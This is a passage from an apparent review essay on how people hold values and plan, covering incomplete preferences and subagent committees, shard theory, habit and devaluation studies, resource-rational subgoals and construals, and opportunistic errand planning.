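Several assumptions in this argument are doubtful for a person. It assumes that the members ignore future offers when they vote but consider them carefully when they write the contract. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, and suggest that evolution or a designer might have settled the contract for members who can't plan. They also assume that the members agree about how likely each offer is. If the free-time member thinks offers of A are much more common than the money member does, there may be no probability they would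 both agree to write into the contract, though they might be able to get round this by betting with each other.

The contract is also difficult to enforce. Once the shopper has B, the free-time member would gain by breaking the contract and refusing A. Traders can go to court, but it isn't clear what would make one part of a person keep a promise to another.

Thornley objected that a committee with foresight doesn't need a contract. If the shopper has A− and knows that B will lead to an offer of A, she can treat the two moves as one plan. Both members prefer A to A−, so they accept. If the offer of A has only a 50% chance of coming, taking B and then A if possible is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 to the money member, the same as A−, and the free-time member gains, so they still accept. With a lower chance, the money member would rather keep A−, and neither choice is worse for both members.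 If the shopper doesn't foresee the offer, she never learns what she missed and has no reason to change her preferences.

Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which trades are coming and that small decision trees hide this difficulty. Thornley's calculation with probabilities seems to answer this objection, at least for an agent that can estimate those probabilities. The contract argument does show that someone with foresight could improve a committee that has none.

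Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with a general rule for choosing plans. Petersen adapts the rule from one in Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless another plan that is acceptable now beat it at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent who reasons backwards with this rule never follows a plan when it could have followed one it prefers.

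Petersen also addresses Steiner's suspicion that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a good memory would come to behave as if it had no gaps. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay when it started. He proves that some gaps remain even for an agent that can't foresee its options, however many choices it makes.

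### Values as learned influences

The members of Wentworth's committee are always present and always have definite preferences. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, which describes a looser collection of parts. They were interested in AI systems that learn from rewards, but they presented the theory first as an account of human values.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, an AI research institute at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates her brain's reward centre, and her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts later come to her more readily in similar situations. She has acquired what Pope and Turner call a *shard*, an influence on her decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate.

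Proponents of the theory make roughly these claims about people:

1. A person's values consist of many shards, most of them inactive at any given moment.
2. Rewards and learning create the shards. Genes supply the reward circuits and the ability to learn, but not detailed values.
3. Most shards concern things in the person's model of the world, like juice or friends. Few of them concern reward itself, which is why people don't simply seek pleasure.
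4. Active shards influence planning by "bidding" for plans. In a baby, a juice shard might bring back a memory of drinking juice, if remembering it has led to juice before.
5. Some shards can plan ahead, and these gain power. A health shard may keep someone away from the sweet shop, so that nothing activates or strengthens her shard for sweets.
6. The order of a person's experiences has a large effect on the values she ends up with, while the details of how her brain is built matter much less.

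If the shopper is a context agent, the gift hamper that reminds her of her dinner party activates the dinner-party context, and she plans using only that context's reward function. In shard theory, the hamper would activate her concern for her friends while her concern about prices stayed active too, and what she bought would depend on the strength of each. But shard theory has no rule for combining these concerns, so we can't calculate what she would buy as we could for the context agent.

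The first claim has some support from research on attention. Rishika Bose's *Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) describes experiments from 2016 in which people had to find circles of particular colours, some of which earned them money. Those colours later caught their attention immediately, and the effect was larger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical that the brain's reward circuits use. Bose accepts that learning from rewards often depends on the situation in this way.

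Her main objection is that it is only one kind of learning. People also imitate each other from infancy, and they probably get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others tell or show them. They can also direct their attention deliberately, for example by deciding to concentrate on a lecture. Against the third claim, she points out that a child can reach for a juice box out of habit without forming a concept of it, and against the fifth, that nobody would struggle with a diet if a plan to be healthy reliably won.

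Bose also doubts that brain structure matters so little, because a dog with a person's experiences would still have a dog's values. This isn't decisive, since the theory allows genes to determine what is rewarding, and that may differ between dogs and people. Other critics have cited twin studies as evidence that many attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replied that genes can affect a trait without specifying it in detail. Skill at mathematics is heritable too, but he doubts that genes encode any mathematics. He suggests that they may instead affect how the relevant parts of the brain learn.

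A commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans*, who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, thought shard theory was right about artificial networks that learn from rewards but "importantly wrong about how humans learn". *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) suggests, half-jokingly, that people seem to be reinventing behaviourism, which explained human behaviour by conditioning, but are now programming agents for which it is true.

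No one has given a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a person. When asked for predictions that could prove the theory wrong, one of its defenders recommended testing its assumptions, such as the claim that the brain learns from rewards. That would be a weak test, because many rival theories share the assumption. Turner later said he had run out of energy before getting past the introductory material. He turned to experiments on artificial networks instead of revising the account of human values, and reported that a network trained to solve mazes had several goals that depended on the situation.

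### Stale popcorn

Psychologists have studied something close to a shard for much longer, and call it a habit. Wendy Wood and David Neal (2007) describe a habit as a tendency to repeat a response when familiar surroundings cue it, whatever the person's current goals. When Wood and other colleagues asked people to record every hour what they were doing, between a third and a half of the entries described things they did almost daily, usually in the same place.

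Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested the idea at a cinema by giving people free popcorn, some fresh and some a week old. People without a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale kind. Those with a strong habit ate about as much of it as of the fresh, even though they didn't like it. When the researchers showed people music videos in a meeting room instead, even those with the habit ate less of the stale popcorn. They also ate less of it in the cinema if they had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

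The stale popcorn is an informal version of a *devaluation test*. An experimenter trains an animal or a person to do something for a reward, then makes the reward less attractive and checks whether the action continues. In Adams's 1982 experiment, rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets either 100 or 500 times. Adams then made the pellets unappealing by letting the rats eat some and giving them injections that made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, no pellets came out, so they couldn't learn anything new from the result. The rats with less training pressed less than before, while those with more training kept pressing, as if the sight of the lever was enough to trigger the action.

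Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported the same pattern in people who pressed buttons for snacks. After one day of training, people pressed less for a snack once they had eaten their fill of it, but after three days they didn't slow down. However, de Wit and colleagues (2018) described five experiments in which extra training failed to produce habits, and a later preregistered project across four laboratories found no overall effect of the amount of training (Pool and colleagues, 2022). An unplanned analysis in that project hinted that training might matter for people under less stress.

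One possible explanation is that people do form habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time to think. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing a particular key for each of several symbols, then swapped two of the keys. After days of practice, people tended to press the old key if they had only about half a second to respond, but pressed the correct one if they had longer.

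A few days of button pressing is also far less practice than years of going to the cinema. The popcorn study looked at long-standing habits, but the researchers couldn't assign them, and people who always eat popcorn may differ from others in other ways. This is less worrying because the same sort of people were put off by stale popcorn in the meeting room.

A devaluation test can distinguish habits from shards. If juice makes a child ill, a shard aimed at juice should weaken, along with every action that serves it, but a habit of reaching for the juice box should persist because the box itself triggers it. The laboratory failures are therefore stronger evidence against habits than against shards. The popcorn eaters' behaviour fits a habit better, but a proponent of shard theory could attribute it to one of the simpler shards. As long as the theory allows both kinds of shard without predicting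 which will form, neither result can be evidence against it.

The distinction matters a great deal when inferring people's values from their behaviour. How much popcorn people eat at the cinema would suggest that some of them don't care whether it is a week old. But when they are moved to another room or made to eat with their other hand, how much they eat depends on whether the popcorn is fresh.

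### Ten thousand models of one person

In a discussion of a later post, Steiner explained his own view of subagents, arguing that an observer can describe one person with many partial models. When he says he likes dancing, he has in mind a model whose states are chunks of a day, such as taking the bus or playing computer games, whereas when he says he likes tasting sugar, the states are brief bodily sensations. The two preferences can conflict, and neither model includes a way to decide between them.

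A commenter thought that Steiner could say nearly all of this without mentioning models, just by saying that people have many preferences that sometimes conflict. He called this "basically a 'subagent' perspective" and gave the example of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Anyone who wants to save lives but doesn't want to kill has conflicting preferences in that situation.

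Steiner accepted the rewording but not the comparison. People sometimes behave as if they consisted of several agents, such as when they psych themselves up, reward themselves for doing chores, or hide temptations from themselves. But he doesn't expect his two preferences about the tram to make him push the lever one way for a while and then the other, as a bargain between two agents might. Modelling a person as a committee with vetoes doesn't work here either, because the member that objects to killing would block diverting the tram, yet most people who consider the case say that diverting it is acceptable.

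Steiner pointed out that we can also describe a thermostat with several models, and nobody concludes that it contains several agents. He said people who talk about subagents usually imagine a couple of dozen, mostly distinct, but he expects more like ten thousand partial models, mostly overlapping. Some would look like subagents, many would be simple patterns, and a few would be larger models with the bargaining inside them.

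The commenter answered that he wanted to know what machinery in the brain produces motivation, while Steiner was asking how an AI could model what a person wants. Steiner still didn't think the parallel was very deep. Their different aims explain part of the disagreement, because a partial model can be useful to an observer even if nothing in the brain corresponds to it. If the shopper hides the biscuits from herself, modelling her as two agents helps predict where she will put the chocolate, but it doesn't explain how she finds the tofu.

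## How people divide and simplify a task

The shopper looking for tofu can't compare every possible route through town. Steiner assumed that people plan such trips in parts and leave out most details. Psychologists have used mazes, maps and board games to test their predictions about where people divide a task and which details they drop.

### Why a halfway point helps

Suppose the shopper is in a strange town, with three streets to choose from at each of six junctions. She has 3⁶ = 729 routes to consider. If she knows that a good route passes the church after three junctions, she can plan the way there and the way on separately, which leaves 2 × 3³ = 54 shorter routes to consider. For a trip twice as long, knowing a halfway point reduces the number from 531,441 to 1,458.

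*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example on a small grid. A program that searched outwards from its starting point examined 49 squares before it reached the goal, but only 26 with one well-placed subgoal. A program that favoured squares closer to the goal examined 28 squares without a subgoal and 13 with one.

A badly placed subgoal makes the trip longer, and some ways of searching don't benefit from any subgoal. Someone who wanders at random until she finds the post office would only lose time by insisting on finding the church first. So which subgoals are good depends on how the person searches.

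### Putting a price on thinking

A person is *resource-rational* if she makes the best use of the limited thinking she can do. The effort of finding a plan matters as well as the plan's quality, so a slightly longer route can be the rational choice if it is much easier to work out. Resource-rationality is one way to make precise Simon's 1955 call for a model of rational choice that fits people's limited knowledge and ability to compute.

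Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, apply this standard to subgoals. In their example, someone leaving work wants to post a letter. She rarely walks from work to the post office, but she knows the way to a café where she stops every morning. The café is roughly on the way, and the route from there to the post office is easier to work out. Let R(s, z) be the value of planning and making the trip from place s to place z. It is minus the number of steps in the trip, minus the time spent searching for the route. With some invented numbers, her options are:

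| | Steps | Search time | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to post office | 12 | 10 | −22 |
| Work to café | 7 | 1 | −8 |
| Café to post office | 6 | 2 | −8 |

To chain subgoals together, the model uses a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of being in one place in terms of the value of being in the next:

V(s) = max over z of [R(s, z) + V(z)]

Here z can be any of her subgoals or the goal itself, and V is zero at the goal. At the café, V is −8. From work, going straight to the post office has a value of −22 and going via the café has a value of −8 + (−8) = −16, so she goes via the café, although the walk is one step longer.

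The model assumes that she uses the same set of subgoals for all her trips around town, and scores the set by its average value over those trips. Suppose that half her trips are to the post office and half are to a park, and that a park trip is worth −15 with or without the café as a subgoal. With the café, her average is (−16 − 15)/2 = −15.5, and without it, −18.5. A central railway station usually makes a good subgoal because it lies near the best route for many different trips, whereas a friend's house on the far side of town helps only when she is visiting that friend.

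### Eight places and three questions

To test the model, Correa and colleagues listed all 11,117 networks that can connect eight places. They drew 30 at random from the 1,676 that had enough long trips for their experiment. Each participant learned one network by making 60 trips in it. A picture represented each place, and the pictures were arranged in a circle in random order so that their positions gave no clue to the distances between places in the network. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their current place, and between trips they occasionally saw the whole network.

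Participants then chose a place they would visit along the way for each of ten trips. For the same trips, they said which place, if any, they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they chose one place they would like to teleport to. The researchers analysed the answers of 806 people, leaving out 146 others whose routes had been much too long.

The experiment compared the model with two other theories of what subgoals are for. Solway and colleagues had proposed in 2014 that people divide a map so that they can describe the best routes as briefly as possible. In 2020, Tomov and colleagues proposed that people look for regions with many connections inside them and few between them. The search-cost model predicted the answers to all three questions better than either theory, provided it assumed that people look one step ahead along every path, then start again and look two steps ahead, and so on,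 much as the psychologist Adriaan de Groot thought chess players do. When the model assumed random wandering instead, it did worse than both rivals. The experiment therefore supports resource rationality only in combination with this method of search.

A much simpler measure, *betweenness*, fitted people's answers even more closely than the best version of the search-cost model, though the two make nearly the same predictions. A place's betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest routes between other places. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut to finding subgoals that save thinking. The search-cost model would then explain why the shortcut works, but not what people do in their heads. Calculating betweenness exactly means finding the best route between every pair of places, and the researchers doubt that their participants did this either.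 People may have a rougher sense of which places they keep having to pass through. This sense can't simply be a memory of how often they had visited each place, because the researchers chose half of the trips to even out the visits, and visit counts predicted the answers less well than betweenness did.

It is harder to tell how much people rely on subgoals when nobody mentions them, because the experiment taught participants what a subgoal is, using a road trip with a stop at the midpoint, and told them during training that setting subgoals might help. The subgoals they named were also only modestly related to the routes they had taken. When a trip had several equally short routes, the route people took agreed with the subgoal they later named 75% of the time, compared with 71% if they had chosen among those routes at random. The researchers point out that participants named their subgoals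 minutes after the trip, which probably weakened the connection.

The wording of the question also affects people's answers. People gave almost the same answers about places to visit and about subgoals, but their teleport choices were less consistent. In one of Solway and colleagues' experiments, people were asked where to put a "bus stop" for making deliveries, and most chose the places that joined two halves of the network. No subgoal is worth having in that network under the 2020 version of the search-cost model. Correa and colleagues suggest that choosing a bus stop may be a different task from planning a route. This seems likely, since someone can want a bus stop outside a busy market without walking through it on every trip.

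### Leaving details out

People can also make a task easier by ignoring part of it. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) defines a *construal* as a simplified version of a task that keeps only some of its causes and effects. For someone crossing a living room, the causes and effects include "if I walk into the sofa, I stop" and "if I pull the coffee table, it moves." She finds the best plan for the simplified room and carries it out in the real one. If she left out the sofa, she may back into it while pulling the table.

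The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U is how well that plan does in the real task, and |c| is the number of details kept. Suppose someone has to cross a maze, and each step costs 1. Wall A blocks the direct route, wall B blocks the most obvious way round A, and wall C stands in a corner out of the way. The shortest open route takes 14 steps. If she leaves out A or B, she may plan a route straight into a wall and get stuck. If she keeps both, she finds the open route, and the construal is worth −14 − 2 = −16. Keeping C as well gives her the same route and a value of −17, so she should ignore C. But she should keep B, even if it is a long way from the route she ends up taking.

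Ho and colleagues call this *value-guided construal*. In their first experiment to test it, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles apiece, and after each maze rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the model kept. The researchers then designed mazes with important obstacles that, like wall B, were far from the best route, and tested people's memory by asking them to choose between two possible positions for an obstacle. The model predicted both how often people chose the right position and how confident they were.

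The researchers used two other groups to test whether people simply remember what they look at or move past. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time but did an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier participant had chosen, so they made the same moves without planning them. The model still helped to explain what the planners remembered after accounting for what these two groups remembered. In another version, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the model would keep. The researchers also compared their model with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route and how often an ordinary search would run into it. On all nine measures, leaving out value-guided construal worsened the predictions the most or second most of any factor.

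The same reasoning applies to the shopper's bicycle light. Before she sets off, it is probably rational to leave the light out of her model of the day. Once the light has failed, including it would gain her 1.5, because she would order a delivery instead of riding on. If that gain outweighs the effort of keeping one more detail in mind, a resource-rational shopper adds the light to her model and changes her plan. A context agent whose day context has no state for the light keeps riding.

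### Staying with the wrong model

But people don't always update their picture of a problem when they should. Psychologists call it *functional fixedness* when someone fails to see that an object has a use other than its usual one. A shopper with a broken light, for example, might never think of her phone as a lamp. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, a paper from 2023, explains such lapses by taking into account the effort of switching from one simplified version of a task to another, in addition to the effort of keeping details in mind. In two online studies, participants could choose between different families of simplifications. The paper concludes that people settle on simple, rigid versions of a task because they avoid both kinds of effort, and that this accounts for their mixture of flexibility and inflexibility.

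If the penalty for switching is 2, the shopper will finish her ride even though she can see that the light is out, because rethinking the trip would gain her only 1.5. She then behaves just like the context agent. We could tell them apart if the danger were greater. If the road were also icy, and riding without a light were worth −10, she would rethink the trip despite the penalty, while the context agent would keep cycling unless its day context had a state for the danger.

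### Adding details along the way

Value-guided construal simplifies a maze by leaving out some obstacles, but working out how well a simplified plan will do in the real maze requires considering all of them. Ho and colleagues used a program that tried every combination of obstacles, 2⁷ = 128 for a maze with seven, and planned a route for each. They didn't claim that people do this, and left open how people find good construals.

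One answer comes from Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. In their model, a person starts with almost nothing in mind except where she is and where she wants to go. She then repeats the following steps:

1. She imagines the next move of her plan.
2. She checks the scene to see whether anything is in the way.
3. If something is, she adds it to her picture of the maze and makes a new plan.
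4. She gradually forgets obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

A planner who builds a single construal as she goes never has to compare construals. If two routes look equally good and a wall blocks one of them, she notices the wall only if she happens to try that route first, whereas value-guided construal always includes it.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from Ho's mazes to compare the new model with value-guided construal. The two models predicted people's answers about equally well in the memory tests, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The new model was clearly better at predicting which hidden obstacles people would uncover with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments of this kind, against 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

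To separate the models further, the researchers asked people to predict where a ball would land after falling through obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but these didn't affect which of five bins it landed in. It had only an even chance of hitting others, but they could greatly change where it landed. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the obstacles that affect where the ball lands, while the new model predicts that they will remember the ones the imagined ball hits. People's memories fit the new model better, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with −0.65 for value-guided construal.

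This is strong evidence against value-guided construal as an account of how people predict falling balls, but weaker evidence about planning, because nobody in that experiment had to choose a route. The new model also depends on a scene that stays still and in view, so people can check it whenever they like. The shopper can't look at the supermarket's shelves while she plans the trip in her kitchen. Chen and colleagues think imagination might take the place of looking, and that in familiar places people may start with details that have mattered before, such as the landmarks of their home town.

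### Stopping after a loss

Even in a simplified task, people can't follow every possible sequence of moves to its end. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied where they stop. They had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and every move won or lost points. The volunteers had to plan two to eight moves, and eight moves can make 256 sequences. The largest gain was 140 points, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group.

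People often stopped thinking about a sequence when they came to a large loss, so they missed gains beyond it. Huys and colleagues call this *pruning*, as in cutting a branch off a tree of possibilities. In the group that could lose 140, pruning did no harm, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the large loss. In the other two groups it lowered people's scores, but they pruned just as much. The researchers therefore regard pruning as a reflex rather than a strategy, and compare it to the way pigeons will peck at a light that signals food even if each peck cancels the food.

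Pruning differs from a strong dislike of losses, though the two can look alike. A loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 leaves a person 40 points ahead. If she ignores everything after the loss, the sequence looks like −100. An observer who assumed that she had considered both moves could explain that value only by supposing that losing 100 felt to her like losing 240. Huys and colleagues found that people minded losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this didn't account for the pruning. People could also overcome the reflex to prune. In shorter sequences, they were more willing to accept a large loss if it came early than if it came late.

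### When people plan well

Human planning looks better in four experiments by a group that included two of Correa's co-authors. The researchers hid the gains and losses on a map until people clicked on them, and made people wait three seconds after each click. They could therefore see what people considered and in what order. They then calculated the best clicking strategy, which weighs the expected gain in points from another click against the time and effort it takes.

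In the first experiment, people earned about 0.9 points less per round than they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 more than they would have by clicking at random. They mostly explored whichever path looked best so far, which is close to the best strategy for that map. When the researchers moved the large gains and losses to the first step of each path, people looked at the start of several paths before going further along any of them. When the large values were at the end and people could click anywhere, they tended to start at the end and work backwards.

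They also departed from the best strategy in consistent ways. On a map where the gains and losses were equally large everywhere, people strongly preferred to look at the first step of a path before the second, although the order made no difference. They did the same in a more realistic task, planning a road trip with the cheapest hotels. The habit did them little harm. When deciding whether to stop planning, people also gave too little weight to how far the best path was ahead of the next best.

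Calling such behaviour optimal risks being circular, because the researchers estimated the cost of a click for each person from that person's clicks. If a theorist could add any mental cost after seeing what people do, every way of planning would be optimal for some set of costs, just as every policy maximises some utility function over histories. This model had only one cost to adjust, and no value of it could explain the preference for starting at the beginning, so the researchers had to add that preference separately. Ho and colleagues were stricter and fixed the cost of a detail before they collected their data.

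The results seem to conflict with Huys's finding that people prune even when it loses them points. This may be because clicking is slow and deliberate, while Huys's volunteers searched in their heads. People may be better at choosing what to look up than at controlling which thoughts they pursue.

### Planning depth and practice

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured how far ahead people look in a game like noughts and crosses. Two players take turns on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four pieces in a row wins. In the researchers' model, a player makes a quick estimate of how good a position is by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row. She then imagines moves and replies, concentrating on the ones that look best, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. *Planning depth* is the length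 of the best sequence of moves she has found, counting both players' moves.

Thirty people played in five sessions, and their estimated planning depth increased with practice. Their rating on the scale used for chess players rose by 90 points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also increased over the first hundred games of 1,000 people who played on a mobile app for fun, so the effect is less likely to be limited to laboratories. People planned more deeply when they had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, but they didn't play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

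The estimated depth was usually between four and six moves, more than players reported and more than earlier studies had found. The researchers warn against taking these numbers literally, because their model plans the later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled. When they added a rule for stopping sooner, the estimates were lower, but they still increased with practice.

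Psychologists have long debated whether experts look further ahead or are better at recognising patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) discuss the game as evidence on this question. Both may be true. After playing, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game. If they recognise these patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

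### The goal and the map

These findings fit some parts of the context agent better than others. A context agent turns "cycle to the shop" into the goal of a smaller plan, and Correa's participants did something similar when they picked a place to pass through. Construals are less like contexts, because a construal keeps the states, actions and goal of the original task and drops only some of the causes and effects, whereas each context has its own states and actions. Ho's participants faced a new arrangement of obstacles each time and picked out the ones that mattered. An agent with a fixed set of contexts could do this only if it already had a suitable context for every arrangement. People seem able to make a small model when they need one, at least if the problem is in front of them.

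The experiments don't test how people move from one context to another, because the experimenter always supplied both the goal and the map. Participants never had to decide whether a problem was about shopping or bicycles, and nothing on the screen could remind them of something unrelated, such as friends coming to dinner. The study of rigidity comes closest to testing this. If switching between simplified versions of a task takes effort, people have a reason to stay with one for a while, as a context agent does, instead of keeping a "soup" of models active. But those participants were also choosing between ways of seeing a task that the experimenter had set.

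Researchers in this field acknowledge the gap between laboratory tasks and everyday planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which tries to infer construals from behaviour, notes that earlier work used simple tasks to keep tight experimental control. In a New York University press release republished by Medical Xpress (2023), Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers behind the four-in-a-row study, called it crucial to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. Someone with an afternoon of errands, for example, has to decide which ones to do, and in what order, before she has anything like a maze to solve.

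## Planning that does not run from the general to the particular

Someone planning an afternoon of errands, unlike someone crossing a maze, has to decide where to go as well as how to get there. In *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978) asked five people to plan such days while thinking aloud, and collected thirty transcripts, or *protocols*, from six versions of the task. The protocols looked like *opportunistic planning*, in which a person works on whichever part of the plan seems most promising, at any level of detail and in any order. Most theories of the time held instead that people settle on a general plan first and then fill in the details.

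### A day in town

The report prints only one protocol, in which a college graduate imagines that he has just finished exercising at a health club at 11:00. He has to collect his car from a garage by 5:30 and would like to see a film at 1:00, 3:00 or 5:00. He also has ten errands, which include meeting a friend for lunch, getting medicine for his dog and buying vegetables. He knows the imaginary town well and has a map of it. The researchers meant the list to be too long to finish that day.

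He first sorts the errands into ones he has to do, like getting the medicine, and ones he could leave, like getting a toy for the dog. Then, with no overall plan, he looks for the errand closest to the health club. While finding the shops on the map, he notices that several are in the southeast of town and decides to head that way. He then sees that one of the two cinemas is near the garage. He plans the end of his day, the film and then the car, before he has chosen his first stop.

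The experimenter then tells him that he has overlooked a restaurant and a florist near the health club. He divides the town into a northwest and a southeast, and plans to do the northwest before lunch. After the florist he picks a grocery, but then realises that he would have to carry the vegetables around all day and they would rot. Without the grocery, the northwest has too few errands to fill the morning, so this detail about the vegetables leads him to drop his general plan and go back to heading southeast.

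Later he imagines taking a short cut through a department store, which brings him to the newsstand, so he adds a gardening magazine that he had classed as optional. On the way to the appliance store he passes the pet shop and adds the toy. By 2:00 he has only the vegetables and the film left, and an hour to fill. He decides to buy the vegetables before the film after all, because they don't spoil as fast as ice cream. In his plan he reaches his car at 5:05 with every errand done, though his timings are probably optimistic, as people's often are.

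### Whether his goal changed

In Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth's interpretation, when the planner adds an extra stop, such as the newsstand, he also redefines what he is trying to achieve that day. They quote the organisation theorist James March, who suggested that we treat action as a way of creating interesting goals, as well as goals as a way of suggesting actions.

But a goal that stays the same can also explain the newsstand stop. Suppose the magazine is worth 1 to him and each minute spent getting it subtracts 0.1. A special trip of 15 minutes would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so he leaves the magazine out of his plan. If his route already passes the newsstand, a 5-minute stop is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so he buys the magazine. This fits his own explanation that the stop will take only a second because he is heading that way anyway.

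Every stop he added was also on his original list. The case for a new goal would be stronger if he had noticed a shop he had never thought of visiting and rearranged his afternoon around it. The protocol does show that he didn't decide which errands to do before deciding how to do them.

### Specialists and a blackboard

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth adapted the design of Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, to explain how details can change a general plan. Their model consists of many *specialists*, rules that each have a condition and an action. The specialists share a record called the *blackboard*. When a new decision on the blackboard meets a specialist's condition, that specialist can add another.

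One part of the blackboard holds the plan, at four levels of detail: the errands to do, the general way round town, the order of the stops, and the exact route between them. Other parts hold facts about the town, features that a good plan should have, and decisions about how to tackle the problem. The last part determines what to think about next, because several specialists may be ready to act at once. The model explains the planner's first general idea as follows:

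1. While looking for the nearest errand, he finds a cinema, the watch repairer and a bookshop on the map, all in the southeast.
2. A specialist that recognises patterns records these as a cluster.
3. The cluster triggers another specialist, which records the idea of organising the day around clusters.
4. A third specialist combines the two records into a general plan to do the southeast errands together.

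The main alternative at the time was *successive refinement*, which breaks a general plan into smaller steps, as task-network planners do. Earl Sacerdoti's 1975 program NOAH worked this way. A strict planner of this kind can't decide which of two shops to visit first until it has a general plan that covers them, but the man with the errands repeatedly makes such decisions without one. He also keeps unconnected pieces of plan for different parts of the day and joins them only later.

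Successive refinement probably puts less strain on memory, because the planner can concentrate on one part of the plan at a time. Opportunistic planning may produce better plans, because a detail can suggest a general approach that the planner would not have started with. People may use both. In a 1977 study by Byrne, people planning dinner menus mostly chose the type of dinner first, then the courses, then the dishes and what to serve with them. Experience alone doesn't seem to explain why people plan menus this way but plan errands opportunistically, since they have plenty of practice at errands. In another 1977 study, an expert geneticist planning experiments took advantage of chance observations far more than the researchers had expected.

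Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth account for the dinner-menu findings by treating "define the problem and refine it" as one method that a planner can choose within their model. This reconciliation is sensible, but it makes the model harder to refute, because the model fits both people who start with the general plan and people who start with the details. To rule anything out, it would have to predict when people will use each method. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth suggested that the familiarity and complexity of the task might matter, but left this for later work.

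### What the protocols can establish

The researchers called the model "largely speculative" and said that it went far beyond their data. They studied only five people. They considered the printed protocol representative, but they chose it because it "illustrates several of our points nicely". The experimenter also interrupted the planner just before he divided the town in two, so that general plan may not have been entirely his own idea. His decision to head southeast is better evidence, because he made it before the interruption. A visible map may also encourage this style of planning, since clusters are easier to see on a map than to notice from memory.

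A less obvious problem is that the researchers infer much that the planner did not say. They list nine decisions for the opening of the protocol, but only two correspond to anything he said aloud: his ratings of the errands and his remark that the day would be busy. They infer the rest, including a decision to treat the task as a scheduling problem. If a theorist may fill in unspoken decisions, a defender of successive refinement could suppose that the planner had a general plan all along. That defence is less plausible because the plan he states aloud keeps changing in response to details. The protocol is therefore good evidence against strict successive refinement, but much weaker evidence for this particular arrangement of specialists.

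Hayes-Roth, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1979) described a computer simulation of the model in *Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* and reported that psychological results confirmed its basic assumptions.

### How a postponed errand comes back to mind

The errand planners had their whole list in front of them, so they never had to remember it. Patalano, Seifert and Hammond (1993), in *Predictive Encoding*, point out that the model therefore has no account of memory. Their example is a man who runs out of orange juice at breakfast, has no time to buy more, and remembers the juice when he passes a shop on his way home. They wanted to know why seeing the shop reminds him.

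In 1984, Birnbaum and Collins proposed treating each postponed goal as a small process that keeps checking whether anything in view could help achieve it. For example, someone searching for food in the wild jumps over a stream and realises that he can drink, though he never planned to look for streams. Patalano and colleagues thought this would take far too much computation, because every object would have to be checked against every goal. They proposed that when a person postpones a goal, she stores it in memory with the things she expects to need for it. When she later notices one of those things for any reason, she remembers the goal.

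To test this, they asked 128 students to imagine snooping around a friend's room. The students read about problems they had to fix before the friend came back, such as getting her ring off their finger. Some students only read the problems, some also read a suggested solution, and some wrote down their own solutions. They then read about objects in the room, such as a jar of Vaseline, and wrote down any earlier problem that each object could help solve.

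| | Objects they had expected to use | Other useful objects |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problems only | – | 74% |
| Read a suggested solution | 81% | 77% |
| Wrote their own solutions | 96% | 74% |

The percentages show how often an object reminded students of the right problem. Expecting to use an object helped a lot when students had thought of it themselves, but hardly at all when they had only read about it.

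Students who wrote their own solutions may have thought of the most obvious tools, which would have reminded anyone of the problem, but this can't be the whole explanation. A drawing pin, for example, suggests rehanging a poster more readily than chewing gum does. These students had thought of about three of the ten useful objects in advance, so they must have recalled the right problem for about eight of the ten overall. If they had only sorted the objects into obvious and less obvious ones, their total would have matched the 7.4 of the students who made no plans.

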